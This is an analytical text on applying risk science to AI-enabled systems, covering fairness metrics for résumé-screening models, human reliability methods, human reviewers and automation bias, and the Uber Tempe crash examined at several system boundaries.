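Researchers who test AI hiring tools for fairness have mostly left uncertainty out of their results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared these tests with the principles of risk science. One common measure, disparate impact, is the selection rate of the least-selected group divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 34% of equally qualified Black applicants, the ratio is 0.85. A ratio below 0.8 counts as discriminatory by a traditional rule of thumb.

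An average ratio of 0.85 therefore seems acceptable, but the average alone does not show how often the ratio falls below 0.8. Suppose that the ratio varies between job openings, roughly following a normal distribution (only roughly, because the ratio cannot exceed 1). With a standard deviation of 0.05, it falls below 0.8 in about 16% of openings. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it does so in about 31%. If the average were 0.75, the same increase in spread would reduce the share of harmful openings from about 84% to 69%.

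Wilson and colleagues took a sample of 21 metrics from 22 studies in an existing survey of fairness in algorithmic hiring. (Their abstract mentions 22 metrics, but their table lists 21.) They checked whether each metric met the mathematical requirements for a probability, and only one did. That metric measures how well a classifier can work out a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the other information a hiring tool uses. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance.

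This result does not by itself show a serious flaw, since a ratio of selection rates is meant to measure the size of a gap rather than a probability. Even the metric that passed concerns whether someone could infer an applicant's gender, which a tool might reveal without treating anyone unfairly. A more important problem is that researchers mostly did not state how much their results vary. Of 28 reports of results, 21 (75%) gave single figures with no measure of variability, and only four gave a measure of variability for every result. In an initial review, Wilson and colleagues found no study that formally described epistemic uncertainty. The studies date from 2018 to 2022, so newer work may be better.

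Wilson and colleagues demonstrated their approach by reanalysing a 2024 study by two of them, Wilson and Caliskan. In that study, three language models ranked résumés for jobs in nine occupations. The researchers added names that signalled Black or white men or women to otherwise anonymous résumés, so that the candidates for each job were equally qualified. One of the original results was that white names had an advantage of about 10% when one model, GritLM, screened accountants and auditors. Another was that white names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The first result describes only the size of a gap, and the second only how often gaps occurred.

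The new analysis compared white and Black men among the top 50 candidates chosen by GritLM and found an average ratio of 0.763. To see how much this average might vary between samples, the researchers resampled the data 5,000 times and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 0.759 to 0.768. The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55.4% of screenings.

They then changed the threshold by defining harm as a statistically significant gap, which they put at 20 candidates from one group against 30 from the other. This gives a threshold of about 0.67, and only 20.7% of screenings fall below it. They gave an interval probability of harm of 19.67% to 56.70%, which includes the confidence limits. They graded the knowledge as weak because the experiment involved strong simplifications, such as having no human reviewer.

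The choice of threshold clearly matters more here than sampling error, though it is less clear that the interval should combine the two thresholds. Wilson and colleagues treat the choice as epistemic uncertainty, but it is partly a value judgment about how large a gap is unfair, which more data on résumés cannot settle. Readers would learn more from seeing the two figures side by side, each with its definition of harm.

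Wilson and colleagues also propose an AI Risk Report Card, a one-page summary for people outside research. Its six parts are the activity, the consequence, its severity, the stochastic (aleatory) uncertainty, the epistemic uncertainty and an overall risk level. The researchers have not yet tested whether the card helps readers.

The example card could mislead its readers. It describes the stochastic uncertainty as "minimal variability" because the confidence interval for the average is very narrow, but the ratios for individual screenings ranged from 0.042 to 1. With enough data, a researcher can estimate an average very precisely even when individual cases vary widely. An employer filling one job needs to know how much the cases vary, as in the example with the average of 0.85.

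### Disputes over the ratings

The criteria for strong and weak knowledge are easy to get wrong. The version that Wilson and colleagues reprint mistakenly matches high uncertainty with strong knowledge instead of weak. Floris Goerlandt, a critic of the scheme, has apologised for an earlier article that required all the conditions for significant uncertainty to be met, when one is enough.

In *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, Goerlandt and Reniers (2017) argue that the wording of the grades is ambiguous. For example, the assumptions may be very reasonable and the experts may agree, but there may be no data and the models may predict poorly. One assessor could call the uncertainty significant because at least one of the conditions for that grade holds, while another could call it moderate because the case lies between the extremes.

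Flage and Aven replied in 2017 with a clearer version. The assessor grades each of the four aspects as strong, moderate or weak, and the lowest grade becomes the overall grade, so every combination has exactly one result. Goerlandt and Reniers accept that this is an improvement, but object that assessors may still disagree about how much data is "much". Assumptions are also hard to grade separately, since models, data and expert opinions all contain assumptions.

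Taking the lowest grade can also penalise an analyst for using more evidence. In one of their examples, an analyst has strong data, strong expert agreement and strong assumptions, and uses no model. If the model category does not apply, the overall grade is strong. A second analyst has the same evidence and adds a crude model. The overall grade drops to weak, although the second analyst knows at least as much as the first.

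Of the 81 possible combinations of grades, 65 are rated weak, 15 moderate and one strong, although Goerlandt and Reniers give the counts as 64, 16 and one. The standard is therefore demanding, but the share of real assessments rated weak may not be 80%, because the combinations are not equally common.

The problem gets worse when analysts combine the grade with a risk level. In some of Aven's earlier work, weak or moderate knowledge could move a risk from low to medium or from medium to high. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that many different risks would then end up in the top category. A medium risk with weak knowledge would look the same as a high risk with strong knowledge, although the medium risk may call for more research and the high risk for an immediate safeguard.

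Wilson and colleagues' card has a similar problem. They rate résumé screening with GritLM as "very high risk" because they judge the harm to be moderate and the uncertainty high. But the ranking criteria they reprint from Aven give moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk. They could defend the higher rating by citing the extreme ratios, near 0.04, in some screenings, but the card does not give that reason.

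A more general objection is that all these grades are subjective. Aven agrees, and says the probabilities are subjective too. In the University of Stavanger podcast, he responds to people who find such numbers arbitrary by saying that the numbers can still be useful if readers understand what they express, and that a company with limited resources has to set priorities somehow. Wilson and colleagues add that a grade of "weak" is not a criticism of the assessment. An open assessment based on poor data may be better than one that has good data but hides its assumptions.

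These replies justify stating the strength of knowledge, but not using the grade in a calculation. If two competent analysts can grade the same evidence differently, a grade is a poor basis for moving a risk across an acceptance limit. Experiments are needed to find out whether analysts agree in practice. Goerlandt and Reniers had earlier proposed a scheme that shows a separate grade for each kind of evidence. This avoids the arbitrary step of combining the grades, but gives managers more to read.

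In the podcast, Aven also keeps the two judgements separate. In one of his examples, the analyst says that a scenario is unlikely, with a probability below 1%, but that the evidence for this is relatively weak. The analyst also describes the evidence, including the assumptions that people could question. An analyst on the gas platform could likewise report a 0.29% chance of a fire in a given year, and add that the knowledge behind this figure is weak because nobody has measured how operators respond after months of false alarms. If the analyst also reported that the platform would exceed its limit if operators failed to act on more than about 12% of warnings, the manager would know what to measure next.

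## How are people and organisations brought into a risk analysis?

On the gas platform, operators fail to act on 10% of warnings. This figure is a human error probability, and human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of probabilistic risk assessment that estimates it. Analysts can rarely estimate it by counting errors, because real leaks are uncommon and nobody logs every lapse. They usually start from a general error rate for simple tasks and adjust it for the conditions of the job.

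### A base rate and eight multipliers

Idaho National Laboratory developed one such method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that the analyst first divides the task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, even just deciding to act. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button. The base error rates are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

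The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors, which are conditions that make errors more or less likely. The method's 2005 manual sets a multiplier for each rating. The table gives some of the unfavourable multipliers for diagnosis.

| Factor | Example of an unfavourable rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely enough | 10 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Complexity | Moderately complex | 2 |
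| Experience and training | Less than about six months | 10 |
| Procedures | Available but poor | 5 |
| Displays and controls | Poor | 10 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading | 50 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue | 5 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 |

A normal rating has a multiplier of 1, and a favourable one has a multiplier below 1. The error probability is the base rate times all the multipliers. Suppose the AI's warning screen on the platform is poor and everything else is normal. The probability of a wrong diagnosis is then the base rate of 0.01 times a multiplier of 10, which is 0.1. The chance of an error in closing the valves adds 0.001, so operators fail on about 10% of warnings.

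After months of false alarms, a rating of "poor" may be too favourable. Whaley and colleagues' examples of "missing or misleading" displays include an instrument with such a bad history that operators ignore it even when it is right. With that rating, the probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and fires on the platform become more than three times as frequent, at 0.0105 a year. The increase comes entirely from one analyst's choice between two adjacent ratings on a worksheet.

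Several bad ratings together can push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The analyst then uses a correction, in which N is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers:

P = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

This amounts to multiplying the odds of failure by M, so the resulting probability always stays below 1. If the display is misleading, stress is high and work processes are poor, M is 50 × 2 × 2 = 200. Multiplying the base probability of 0.01 by M would give 2, whereas the corrected probability is 0.67.

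Switching between the two formulas can make a better-run platform appear to have a higher error rate. If work processes on the same platform were good, with a multiplier of 0.8, M would be 80 and the plain product 0.8. No correction would apply, so the estimate would stay at 0.8. Using the correction in both cases gives 0.45 with good work processes and 0.67 without, which at least puts them in the right order.

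SPAR-H also has a lower limit of 0.00001 for a single error probability. Whaley and colleagues justify it by pointing out that an operator might have a fatal heart attack, a risk they put at about one in a million per hour for men in their forties. An analyst who calculates a smaller error probability has probably left out more likely reasons for failure.

Under another rule, which matters more for uncertainty-based risk, an analyst who lacks the information to rate a factor marks it "insufficient information", which has a multiplier of 1. A platform where nobody has checked for fatigue therefore gets the same error probability as one where the operators are known to be rested. The worksheet records the difference, but only the error probability goes into the event tree, which therefore omits what Aven wants analysts to report as strength of knowledge.

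### Fourteen crews in a simulator

For a long time, nobody had systematically compared the predictions of the many HRA methods with what crews do. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports a large test at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through simulated emergencies in a full-scale control room. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

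There were two kinds of emergency, each with an easy and a hard version. In the first, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. All 14 crews succeeded in the easy version. In the hard version, the radiation readings that would normally reveal the rupture had also failed, and seven crews did not succeed.

In the second kind, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start an emergency cooling method called bleed and feed before the generators dried out. The hard version included faulty water-level readings, and seven of the ten crews analysed started bleed and feed too late. Some were so absorbed in following the procedure for restoring the water that they did not question the levels on their screens. Three crews started in time, but two of them were responding to high pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit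 rather than to the water levels.

Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the analysts' predictions differed by up to a factor of about 100 for the ruptured tube and about ten for the lost water supply. Some predictions for the hardest tasks were much too optimistic. Sometimes the analysts had correctly described what would make a task difficult but had not raised the error probability to match. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator cannot get a safe upper estimate just by choosing the right method.

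The test was better at revealing overly optimistic predictions than at checking low error probabilities. Seven failures in ten attempts are strong evidence that a task is hard. But after no failures in ten attempts, the NRC's 90% interval for the error probability still spanned about three orders of magnitude, so very different predictions could all fall inside it. The test also did not examine whether two teams using the same method would get the same answer, so some of the spread may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

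Even the smaller spread would be serious for the platform. If different teams put the operators' failure rate anywhere between 3% and 30%, the calculated fire rate would range from about one in 640 years to about one in 150 years. The platform could therefore pass or fail the hypothetical limit of one in 300 years depending on which team did the analysis. HRA may be more useful for describing how a task goes wrong, because a company can use that description to decide what to fix even when the probability is unreliable.

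### From the control room to the budget

An operator's mistake often results from decisions that other people made months earlier. *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* (Paté-Cornell, 1993) uses risk analysis to trace such causes for the fire that killed 167 people on the North Sea platform in July 1988. On the evening of the fire, the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded. The crew had put the fire pumps on manual control so that the intakes would not suck in divers, and nobody could reach the pumps during the fire.

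Paté-Cornell started with the basic events of the accident, identified the decisions and actions that influenced each one, and then looked for their organisational causes. For example, the leak was a basic event, restarting the pump was an action, and the poor handover between shifts was an organisational cause. Tracing the leak back to the handover suggests changing how the shifts share information, which could prevent other accidents as well. A purely technical analysis might have led to a recommendation for a more reliable pump instead.

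A post-mortem has the advantage of knowing which chain of events occurred. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, turned the approach into a model for accidents that have not happened yet. SAM stands for system, actions and management. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates it with a ship that loses propulsion, drifts and runs aground:

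- At the system level, the analyst estimates the probabilities of losing propulsion, failing to control the drift, running aground and spilling various amounts of oil.
- At the level of actions, the analyst makes these probabilities depend on people's work. Poor maintenance makes a loss of propulsion more likely, and a skilled crew has a better chance of controlling the drift.
- At the management level, maintenance quality depends on time and budget, and crew skill depends on how the company hires and manages its staff.

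The National Academies criticise a risk assessment of oil shipping in Prince William Sound, Alaska, for assuming that human error causes 80% of risk and technical failure 20%. The split depends on how far back the analyst traces the cause. A loss of propulsion will be called technical if the analyst stops at the engine, but human if the analyst goes back to the maintenance schedule. The proportion also varies between ships and kinds of accident. With a fixed 80%, analysts can even count one mistake twice, first as a human error and then as part of the technical failure it caused.

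Management can also make supposedly independent failures happen together. On the gas platform, each of the two detector networks fails 10% of the time, and the original fault tree multiplied these figures to give a 1% chance of losing both. Suppose instead that maintenance is under budget pressure a quarter of the time. Each network then fails 28% of the time under pressure and 4% otherwise, which still averages 10%. But the chance of losing both is now

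(0.25 × 0.28²) + (0.75 × 0.04²) = 0.0196 + 0.0012 = 0.0208

This is twice the original figure, although neither network has become less reliable on average. Nearly all of the chance of losing both networks comes from the periods of budget pressure. A company that halved the time it spends under that pressure would nearly halve this chance without buying more detectors.

The arithmetic is easy, but few companies could say how much a 10% budget cut raises the chance of a miscalibrated detector, so analysts rely on expert judgement for the inputs. Later models keep the same basic structure. *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011) describes a version for the offshore industry in which a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, represents organisational influences and supplies inputs to ordinary fault and event trees. According to *Quantitative risk modelling in the offshore petroleum industry*, a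 review of such models, the industry's risk analyses still concentrated on technical safety systems and largely left out findings from other fields.

### Safety culture

An organisation's safety culture is its shared attitudes and habits about danger, such as whether people admit mistakes and whether a junior operator feels able to stop production. It is a background condition rather than an event, so it has no branch of its own in an event tree. Instead, it changes the probabilities on many branches at once, as budget pressure does for the two detector networks.

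SPAR-H includes safety culture under work processes, which Whaley and colleagues call a "catch-all" factor. This factor also covers communication, supervision, planning and relations between crew members. If a crew communicates well but its managers discourage bad news, the analyst has to give both a single rating, normally based on whichever matters most. A poor rating doubles the probability of a diagnosis error and multiplies the probability of an action error by five. On the platform, this would raise the operators' failure rate from about 10% to about 20%. But the analyst rates each task separately, and could easily miss that the same culture also affects the maintenance crew.

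Culture also affects the data analysts use. In *Safety in Context* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, notes that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School adds that people keep quiet because of hierarchy, or because they fear looking incompetent or negative.

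Suppose the platform's operators ignore 20 of 100 genuine warnings but log only 10 of those failures. An analyst who trusts the log will conclude that they ignore 10% of warnings. If a new manager then persuades them to report 18 of the 20, the logged rate will rise to 18% and the platform will seem more dangerous, even though its culture has improved. A low rate of logged failures is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has checked how willing people are to report them.

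More monitoring may not solve this. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described students using an AI-based surgical training system who were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally. A log of ignored warnings could similarly lead operators to shut down production at every warning. The log would then stay empty, but it wouldn't show whether the operators could recognise a real leak.

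### Why a human reviewer is not an independent barrier

Companies often rely on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. In the platform's event tree, operators could not notice a leak without a warning, but suppose they also watch the pressure gauges. The AI misses 5% of leaks. If the operators miss 10% of leaks, independently of the AI, both miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of leaks. If the operators instead miss 60% of the leaks that the AI misses, both miss 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%, six times as many.

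Operators might do so much worse on those leaks for two main reasons. First, the same leaks may be hard for both the AI and the operators. A small leak on a windy day, for example, may barely register on the detectors or the gauges. Second, operators may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system in place of one's own attention and judgement. An operator who has learned that the AI usually raises an alarm when there is a leak may take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. Better sensors could help with the first problem but might make the second worse.

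HRA has a standard way to handle linked failures. In THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), from 1983, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of a second failure after a first. The table applies these formulas to the platform, where the operators' ordinary miss rate, n, is 10%.

| Dependence | Formula | Operators miss, when the AI is silent | Leaks nobody notices |
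|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | n | 10% | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19n) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6n) / 7 | 23% | 1.1% |
| High | (1 + n) / 2 | 55% | 2.8% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

THERP was written for people, so applying it to an AI and an operator is questionable. The Halden crews also showed that dependence can be weaker than analysts expect. Seven crews started bleed and feed too late to stop the generators drying out, but all seven started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts predicted too many failures because they assumed that a crew that failed once would probably fail again. The NRC concluded that analysts had paid too much attention to fixed features, such as whether the same crew was involved, and too little to new information that arrives as an emergency develops.

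The same reasoning helps to judge a human reviewer. An operator who looks only at the AI's screen has no new information when the AI is silent, so dependence is probably high. If the operator can also hear from a colleague near the pipe, they have a real chance of correcting the AI. Adding a second reviewer at the same screen would probably help much less than giving the first one another source of information.

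An overall test of the operators would not reveal the problem. If they miss 60% of the leaks that the AI misses and about 7% of the rest, their average miss rate is still about 10%. The company would need to test them on leaks that the AI misses. With 0.2 leaks a year, of which the AI misses 5%, it would have to wait 2,000 years to see 20 of these. It could instead stage leaks in a simulator with the AI silenced. If the operators missed 12 of 20 staged leaks, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would run from about 36% to 81%. This interval is wide, but it excludes the 10% that independence would imply.

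A more accurate AI could make the combination worse. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard University worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Suppose that the AI's miss rate on the platform falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the operators, who used to check independently, relax and now miss 60% of the leaks that it misses. The share of leaks that nobody notices rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the operators were already missing 60%, however, the better AI could only help, because the unnoticed share would start at 3% and end no higher than 2.5%, even if the operators then noticed nothing.

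Bates gave an expert opinion and did not measure the effect, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Whaley and colleagues note that people are bad at monitoring for long periods and that their performance typically drops after about 30 minutes. The Halden crews who did not question their faulty water-level readings were trained professionals in a simulator, where they had good reason to expect trouble. The experiment shows that skilled people can overlook faulty information, but because the readings came from ordinary instruments, it does not show how often they would do so with an AI.

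A reviewer works as a barrier only if they have the information to see that something is wrong and enough time and authority to act. Missy Cummings of George Mason University described a case in which people could oversee self-driving cars but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

AI can also change the work that is left to people. Banks described a call centre that automated its easy calls, leaving staff with one difficult call after another, and their stress and anxiety rose. If an AI on the platform dealt with all the obvious leaks, the operators would face only the ambiguous ones, with less practice to draw on. An analyst could not assume that the operators' error rate from before the AI was introduced still applied, because their job would have changed.

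### One multiplier for the whole system

In *The Missing Variable* (December 2025), Niclas Flehmig, Mary Ann Lundteigen and Shen Yin of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology try to include all of this in the definition of risk itself. They multiply Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences by a factor for sociotechnical alignment (STA):

R = STA × {(sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ)}

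STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it, and a higher one increases it. STA depends on three scores. The technical score reflects, for example, how clearly the AI's developers communicate its limits. The human score covers the operators' competence and trust, and the organisational score covers safety culture and training. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1.

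The authors apply the idea to a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The authors compare a basic design with one that adds a component to monitor the AI and another to check its input data. In a conventional event tree, these additions reduce the number of missed predictions, so the calculated risk falls. The authors object that the additions also complicate the operators' job. For instance, operators may not know what to do when the AI and its monitor disagree.

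This warning is sensible and resembles the false-alarm problem on the gas platform. But the paper does not calculate STA for either design, so its case cannot show whether the safeguarded design is more or less dangerous. The paper acknowledges that the case is not a formal validation.

They also do not specify how to combine the three scores, and that choice can determine whether the gas platform meets the limit of one fire in 300 years. If the platform scores 0.8 for technology, 0.8 for people and 1.6 for organisation, the average is 1.07, which would raise the fire rate from 0.0029 to 0.0031 a year and keep it within the limit. Using the worst score, 1.6, would raise the rate to 0.0046, well over the limit. Averaging can also break the rule that one bad score keeps STA from falling below 1, since scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.6 average about 0.87. Setting a minimum of 1 whenever any score is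 bad would fix that, but it would not change the platform's 1.07.

The range of adjustment is another problem. If the platform's operators ignored every warning, fires would be about seven times as frequent, but STA can at most double the calculated risk. Yet it could reduce that risk almost to zero for a company with excellent scores. The range should leave at least as much room to raise the risk as to lower it.

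A single multiplier also hides which scenarios have changed. The authors say the multiplication sign "indicates interaction", but they do not define the operation further. The simplest reading is that STA multiplies every likelihood. The next table compares the result of doing this with the actual effect of operators failing to act on 20% of warnings instead of 10%. An STA of about 1.66 gives the correct total for fires.

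| Outcome, times per year | Original | Operators fail on 20% | Original × 1.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small release | 0.1710 | 0.1520 | 0.2830 |
| Large release after a warning | 0.0171 | 0.0342 | 0.0283 |
| Fire after a warning | 0.0019 | 0.0038 | 0.0031 |
| Large release without a warning | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0149 |
| Fire without a warning | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| All leaks | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.3310 |

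The multiplier increases the estimated number of leaks by two thirds, although operators' distrust of a warning does not cause leaks. It also increases the estimate for small releases, which occur when everything works. Limiting STA to the harmful outcomes would remove both errors, but it would still increase the estimate for fires without a warning, even though their number has not changed. A manager might then spend money on the AI when the problem is in the control room.

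Flehmig and colleagues found no methods that explicitly include sociotechnical factors in the mathematical expression of risk, though they describe their search as targeted and not exhaustive. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because SPAR-H has multipliers for stress, training and work processes, and SAM connects budgets to accident probabilities. Both methods apply these effects to the particular events they change. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can already capture sociotechnical factors indirectly, but worry that analysts may then neglect them. A required STA score would at least prompt someone to ask about training and culture, so its three headings could be a useful checklist even if the score were not used as a multiplier.

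A break-even calculation would be more informative for the decision in their case study, which is whether to add safeguards that may confuse operators. If a monitor on the gas platform halved the AI's miss rate to 2.5% and operators still failed to act on 10% of warnings, fires would fall from 0.0029 to 0.00245 a year. But if the extra complexity raised the operators' failure rate to about 12.3%, the benefit would disappear. A simulator experiment would need roughly 3,000 warnings with each design to detect such a small increase reliably, but only about 200 to detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

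## Where should the boundary of an AI-enabled system be drawn?

A system's boundary separates what an analyst examines from what they take as given, and an analysis can find only the risks whose causes lie inside it. Adding a monitor to the gas platform's AI looks like an improvement to an analyst who studies only the AI, but they may conclude that it makes no difference if they also study the operators. Similarly, an analyst has to include the company's budget to notice that a maintenance cut can disable both detector networks at once.

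The analyst has to make assumptions about whatever lies outside the boundary, and these assumptions affect the result. Aven treats them as part of the background knowledge, K. A narrow boundary can be acceptable if the analyst writes the assumptions down and someone checks them.

### Rasmussen's levels and drift

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark (not the Norman Rasmussen of the Reactor Safety Study), argued for a very wide boundary. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes safety as the work of people at several levels, from legislators down to those who handle the hazard. The table gives examples of these levels for the gas platform.

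| Level | Example on the platform |
|---|---|
| Government | Parliament passes a law on safety at work |
| Regulators and associations | The petroleum regulator turns the law into rules for offshore installations |
| Company | Directors set the safety policy and the budget |
| Management | The platform manager plans shifts and maintenance |
| Staff | Operators answer warnings, and technicians calibrate detectors |
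| Work | Gas flows through the pipes |

Laws, policies and plans pass down the levels, and reports of what is happening pass up. Researchers usually study each level separately, with lawyers and political scientists studying the top levels and engineers studying the bottom ones. Rasmussen thought this left out the interaction between levels, which matters most when technology is changing quickly. Management changes more slowly than technology, and legislation changes more slowly still.

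Rasmussen also explains how a system can become dangerous while everyone in it does normal work. No instruction covers every situation, so people try out small variations. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe performance. Backup defences hide this drift, because skipping one check has no visible effect as long as the others work.

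On the platform, a contractor might start calibrating the detectors every two months instead of monthly, and the control room might stop sending someone to look for small leaks. Each change saves time and seems safe because the other check still exists. Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the schedule had each made decisions that suited their own work, and none could easily see the combined effect.

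Rasmussen concludes that nobody can model the whole system by adding up models of its parts, because people adapt when one part changes. If engineers add a safety margin, for example, people may use it up by working faster. Rasmussen therefore prefers to make the limits of safe work visible and let people practise near them.

The evidence for drift comes largely from accident investigations. These can show that cost pressure preceded a disaster, but they leave out companies that faced the same pressure and had no accident. Drift is therefore a good reason to look at budgets and workloads, but an analyst cannot use it to estimate how much a given budget cut raises the risk.

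### The Tempe crash at three boundaries

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The facts below come from the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

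The narrowest boundary contains only the driving software. Its records show what happened in the last few seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving at first, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
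| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving at first, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

This boundary reveals several design faults. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. If the hardest braking the software was permitted to use could not prevent a crash, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

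These findings are useful. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. But the narrow boundary does not explain why anyone thought the delay was acceptable. The software reported no fault during the trip, and its radar detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, so the system would have passed a test of detection alone.

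The delay is easier to understand if the boundary includes the whole car and its safety driver. Uber's engineers relied on the driver to act while the software waited, although the software gave no alert when the delay began. The driver was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and phone records show that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

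The wider boundary also reveals a missing barrier, the emergency braking built into the Volvo car. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with that braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

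The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also looked at the company and the state. An analysis limited to the driver might simply recommend a more disciplined one. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had given drivers a tablet that made recording events easier, and the smaller crew let it run more test cars. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. These cases are weak evidence of how common phone use was among Uber's 254 Tempe drivers, because supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported a problem.

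Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan, but it used motorised dummies to train its drivers to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. One part of the company was therefore preparing for a hazard that the software's designers had not properly provided for. This resembles Aven's unknown knowns, except that the missing knowledge was inside the same company.

Arizona's rules added little protection. Developers had to send the state a written statement about safety only if they tested cars with nobody inside. The state thus treated a driver as a sufficient safeguard without asking how the company would keep the driver attentive. Partly in response to the crash, Pennsylvania later asked developers testing above 25 mph to use a second person or give a single driver enhanced training.

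Removing the second person saved effort and had no immediate visible effect, which fits Rasmussen's account of drift. The lack of a safety division fits less well, because the company never had one to drift away from.

Even the widest of these boundaries, which includes Uber and the state regulator, leaves out the city's road designers. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick surface that looked like a footpath, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Signs warned pedestrians not to cross, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB could not establish how Herzberg had reached the median. A wider boundary is also no substitute for examining the software, because an analyst who looked only at budgets and regulations would have missed the discarded tracking history.

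### Macrae's five domains

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used 48 public documents about the crash to build SOTEC, a general framework named after its five domains of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

| Domain | Source of risk | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on each other | New software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests |
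| Organisational | How people manage and supervise the work | Nobody routinely checked whether drivers were paying attention |
| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | The car relied on experimental software for all collision avoidance |
| Epistemic | What people know, and what they fail to learn | Serious near misses reportedly went unreviewed for several days |
| Cultural | Shared values and beliefs | Staff reportedly felt pressure to maximise the miles driven |

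The framework is useful because engineers could easily consider only the technological row. Its domains overlap. Macrae lists the removal of the second crew member as an organisational problem, because it weakened supervision, and as an epistemic one, because one fewer person could notice odd behaviour, and also links it to the cultural emphasis on mileage. An analyst who scored each domain separately and added the scores would count the same decision several times.

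The evidence is also weaker towards the bottom of the table. The car's records establish the one-second delay, while much of what Macrae reports about culture comes from journalists and their sources. For example, they linked the limits on emergency braking to a new target of at most one "bad experience" per ride. That link is compatible with Uber's explanation about false alarms but is harder to confirm. Macrae calls the SOTEC framework provisional. It contains 24 patterns of failure, all illustrated from one crash, and without a comparison company nobody can tell which of them made the crash more likely. SOTEC is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a way to measure risk.

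Hayes and Skogstad (2025) used it this way for aviation in *From Rigid Orderliness to Barely Controlled Chaos*. They interviewed experts in aviation safety and AI and drew up a preliminary set of risks in the five domains. At the time, the industry allowed AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and banned machine learning in flight operations, though regulators planned to allow more.

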